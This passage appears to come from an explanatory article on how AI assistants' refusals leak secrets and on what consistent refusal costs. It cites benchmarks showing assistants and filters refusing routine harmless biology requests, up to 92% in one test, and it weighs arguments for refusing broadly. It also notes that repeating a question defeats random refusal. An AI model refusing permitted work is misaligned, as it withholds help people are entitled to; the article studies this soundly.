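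The developer sets a limit on the average leak per question. The system has to stay within it even for the most revealing question and the best-placed asker the developer has considered. The paper's example of such a system adapts a survey method that protects respondents' privacy. The assistant answers each question with a fixed probability, t, and otherwise returns a safe reply such as an empty message:

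t = allowed leak ÷ worst-case leak, up to a maximum of 1

If the allowed leak is 0.1 and the worst case is 0.8, t is 0.125, so the assistant answers one in eight of these questions and keeps one eighth of its usefulness on them.

With that value of t, the drug company's assistant would give about 45 of the 360 harmless answers and confirm about five of the 40 cuts. The limit applies to the average, so it allows an occasional complete disclosure. A company might tolerate that for a few medicines, but the limit wouldn't protect a door code, because a single disclosure would be enough to let someone in.

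The limit also weakens as people ask more questions, and several harmless-looking answers can add up to a forbidden one. The system can't reliably track what someone has already learned, because they can always start a new conversation. For k questions, the paper proves that the total leak is at most k times the limit for one question, plus an amount for any dependence between the replies. Even without that extra amount, eight questions could leak 0.8, as much as one unrestricted answer. If the assistant randomly decides each time whether to answer, someone who repeats a question eight times has a 66% chance of getting an answer. Keeping the total for eight questions to 0.1 would mean answering only one question in 64.

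Another result limits how much a legitimate user can learn from any system that keeps to the leak limit, whether or not it refuses at random. The user's gain can't exceed the sum of three amounts:

- the allowed leak
- whatever would remain uncertain about the user's question if they knew the forbidden answer
- whatever the reply reveals about permitted conclusions

A patient asking about side effects may lose nothing, because knowing which medicines the company will cut wouldn't answer that question. But if the company will cut a patient's tablets and the patient asks about that, they can learn little more than the allowed leak. The theorem gives only a maximum for how useful the assistant can be, so a real system could be much less useful.

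The calculation of t assumes that a refusal carries no information, which is true if the assistant refuses purely at random and t is the same for every question. If a developer raised t for harmless questions so that the assistant could answer more of them, the assumption would be false, because refusals would then be more common for questions about the secret.

The estimate of usefulness assumes that a refusal is worth nothing to the user. A refusal that sends a patient to a pharmacist is worth something, so the estimate of one eighth may be too low for a single question. It may be too high for automated work, because one refusal can stop a whole task. An assistant with a one in eight chance of completing each step of a three-step task finishes about one task in 500.

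### Secrets caught and harmless questions refused

*Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (Rollings, O'Sullivan and Kulshrestha, 2023) describes an early experiment with small models that answered questions by copying phrases from a text. The researchers marked up to 32 passages as secret and had a second system answer each question from those passages alone. If the two systems gave similar answers, a filter blocked the main system's reply. The researchers measured both the secrets the filter missed, which they called "leakage", and the harmless answers it blocked, which they called "paranoia".

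| System | Correct answers | Leakage | Paranoia |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no protection | 91% | 43% | 0% |
| RoBERTa with the filter | 65% | 25% | 3% |
| Custom model with the filter | 65% | 23% | 4% |
| RoBERTa with secret sentences removed from its text | 67% | 26% | 0% |

An unprotected system should reveal a secret whenever it can answer a question about one, so the 43% is probably a share of all questions. If the 3% is also a share of all questions, the filter blocked more than 3% of the harmless ones. The fall in correct answers overstates the loss of helpfulness because it includes the secrets the filter was supposed to withhold.

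The filter wrongly blocked safe answers and let secret ones through. It blocked "three" as the number of weight rooms in a sports centre because a secret passage about chemistry produced the answer "two". It let through the secret answer "Mount Kenya" because the second system had named a different mountain.

By these measures, consistent refusal reduces leakage to zero and raises paranoia to 100% within the class. But the measures count only secrets that appear in answers, so they would miss a secret that a user inferred from a refusal. Rollings and colleagues wanted to hide the filtering from users, but this would prevent such inferences only if no user noticed the filtering.

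### How often current assistants refuse harmless requests

Three groups measured refusals of harmless biology requests in 2026. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 questions that they thought an assistant should always answer, many deliberately close to dangerous subjects. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, which can open data files and run software, 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 requests for computational work on ordinary human proteins.

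| Measured by | Harmless requests | Systems tested | Lowest refusal rate | GPT-5.5 | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | 144, each asked 10 times | 52 models | About 0% | About 2% or less | 24% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61, each run 3 times | 16 combinations of model and agent software | 7% | 44% | 74% (a Claude Opus model) |
| Weidener and colleagues | 47, each asked 5 times | 19 models | 0% | 58% | 92% (Kimi K2.6) |

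GPT-5.5 could look almost fully open or very restrictive depending on which test someone cites. General questions about biology rarely set off its safeguards, but requests to design or analyse something often did. Wintermute and colleagues use their routine tasks to measure how strict a system is, but they warn that the tasks aren't "perfectly safe", so a refusal isn't always a mistake.

Most of the refusals in Weidener and colleagues' test came from the developers' filters. Filters blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Refusal rates also varied widely by task. The four Claude models they tested refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein, but 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

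Developers' own reports give less information about over-refusal rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1's security filters still block some harmless requests. It also reports that they make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't an over-refusal rate.

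Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Independent measurements of over-refusal seem scarcer for chemistry and security than for biology.

### Whether the lost answers buy any secrecy

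A high refusal rate makes refusals less informative only if the assistant refuses harmless and dangerous requests about equally often. *RefusalBench* comes close to testing this, because each harmless request has a counterpart with the same task but a more dangerous protein. The last column shows the refusal rate for dangerous ("dual-use") requests divided by the rate for harmless ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Likelihood ratio |
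|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 27 |

Weidener and colleagues score models by the gap between the two rates, so Grok 4.20 does best. They criticise Opus 4.7 for refusing more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6 but no more dual-use ones. An auditor trying to prevent leaks would rank the models in the opposite order, because a refusal from Grok reveals much more about the request than one from Kimi does.

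In this case, however, the extra refusals protect almost nothing, because the asker can look up the classification that Kimi's refusals conceal. Each request names its protein and organism, and the researchers sorted the proteins using public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms.

Refusing many requests doesn't guarantee consistency either. Nearly all the systems that Wintermute and colleagues tested refused routine tasks more often than the 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. The routine tasks contained alarming words, while the hazards were hidden in attached files, so the filters seem to have reacted mainly to wording. Scientists were denied answers to routine questions, and the systems still failed to refuse many of the hazardous tasks.

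### Ways to reduce the cost

Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny part of biology needs restricting. They propose refusing the most dangerous material to the general public, giving verified researchers access to a second group of topics, and answering everything else. Results from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that better targeting is possible. Between May and July 2026, its refusal rate on the benchmark's 398 restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answer rate on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points.

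No model was both very strict and very precise. The models that refused over 90% of restricted prompts, all of them Claude models, also refused between 11% and 24% of the harmless ones. More accurate refusals also reveal more about what is restricted, so narrow refusal classes work best when the list of restricted items is already public.

The drug company's assistant could give the same partial answer to all 400 questions. It could say that it doesn't discuss future production, that patients shouldn't change their dose, and that a pharmacist can help if a medicine becomes unavailable. This would prevent some of the harm from the false rumour without revealing anything about a particular medicine.

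OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself and chose difficult conversations for its main safety benchmarks, so the results don't show how often ordinary users get a needless refusal.

Partial answers can single out dangerous requests just as refusals can. The pooled results of Weidener and colleagues showed no sign of this, with partial or evasive replies to 18% of harmless requests and 13.5% of dual-use requests. An individual model could still give such replies more often to dual-use requests.

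A developer can lift some refusals for people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. As of September 2026, approved life scientists could use Mythos 5.1 with looser restrictions on biology, and Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for security professionals. Wintermute and colleagues think a platform for verified scientists should follow a different standard from a consumer assistant.

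If a quarter of the drug company's questions came from pharmacists who had signed a confidentiality agreement, verified access would restore about 90 of the 360 harmless answers. The company would also tell them about ten of the planned cuts, so it would have to trust them. Patients would still get refusals. Descriptions of these programmes don't show how many needless refusals they prevent.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Other users don't face the stricter rule, but a user who notices a sudden increase in refusals may infer that OpenAI has flagged them.

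**A small, measured leak.** The drug company could refuse questions about the 40 medicines on the list and some of the others, chosen at random:

| Other medicines refused | Harmless answers given | Chance that a refused medicine is on the list | Average leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 180 | 180 | 18% | 0.06 |
| 90 | 270 | 31% | 0.11 |
| 0 | 360 | 100% | 0.23 |

If the assistant also refuses questions about 180 other medicines, it can still give half the harmless answers, and the probability that a refused medicine is among the cuts rises from 10% to 18%. If it instead answered each question with a fixed probability, it could give only about 94 harmless answers for the same average leak, and it would confirm about ten of the cuts. The company therefore does better by adding refusals than by answering at random.

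The set of 180 medicines has to stay fixed, because repeated questions would otherwise show which medicines the assistant always refuses to discuss. Outside knowledge also makes the leak more serious. An analyst who already gave a medicine an even chance of being on the list would raise that to 67% after a refusal. No one seems to have tested this method on an AI assistant, so the company would need to check the actual refusal rates with matched questions.

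### When consistency is worth its price

A developer can compare the harm that consistent refusal prevents with the harm it causes. Consistency is worth its price if:

secrets protected × reduction in the chance of disclosure × harm per disclosure > harmless answers lost × average harm of losing one

Consistent refusal prevents fewer disclosures when askers could learn the information elsewhere. Suppose selective refusals would reveal every cut, but half the cuts would become known through wholesalers anyway. Consistent refusal then prevents 20 early disclosures but gives up 360 answers, so it is worthwhile only if each disclosure does more than 18 times as much harm as a missing answer. That is plausible if early news would make patients stockpile a medicine that others need. If the standard advice about doses and pharmacists halved the harm of a missing answer, the threshold would fall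 to nine times the harm of a missing answer without that advice.

The case for consistency is weaker when another assistant will give the information. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts in the test by Marshall and colleagues, so someone refused by a stricter model could often ask DeepSeek instead. The graders checked only whether a reply contained the kind of information requested, not whether it was correct, so a stricter model's refusals might still help someone decide which of DeepSeek's answers to take seriously.

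Only ten of the 398 prompts drew refusals from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. A developer has more reason to refuse a broad class of requests consistently on subjects like these, because users can't easily turn to another assistant. If all developers adopted the common minimum standard that Marshall and colleagues want, the information would be harder to get elsewhere, and each developer's refusals would matter more.

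| Secret | Harm of disclosure | Available elsewhere? | Harmless answers lost | Is consistent refusal worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A door code | High | No | Almost none | Yes |
| The 40 medicines | Moderate to high | Partly | 360 of 400 | Probably, with a useful standard reply |
| One person's deleted record | Potentially high for that person | Sometimes | Answers about everyone else | Rarely |
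| Which organisms are on an official danger list | Low, because the list is public | Yes | Up to 92% of harmless requests in one test | No |

The third row is the hardest to accept, because protecting one person from harm makes the assistant less helpful to everyone who uses it. If refusing questions about everyone would make the assistant too unhelpful, the developer should tell people who request a deletion that the assistant's refusals might reveal it.
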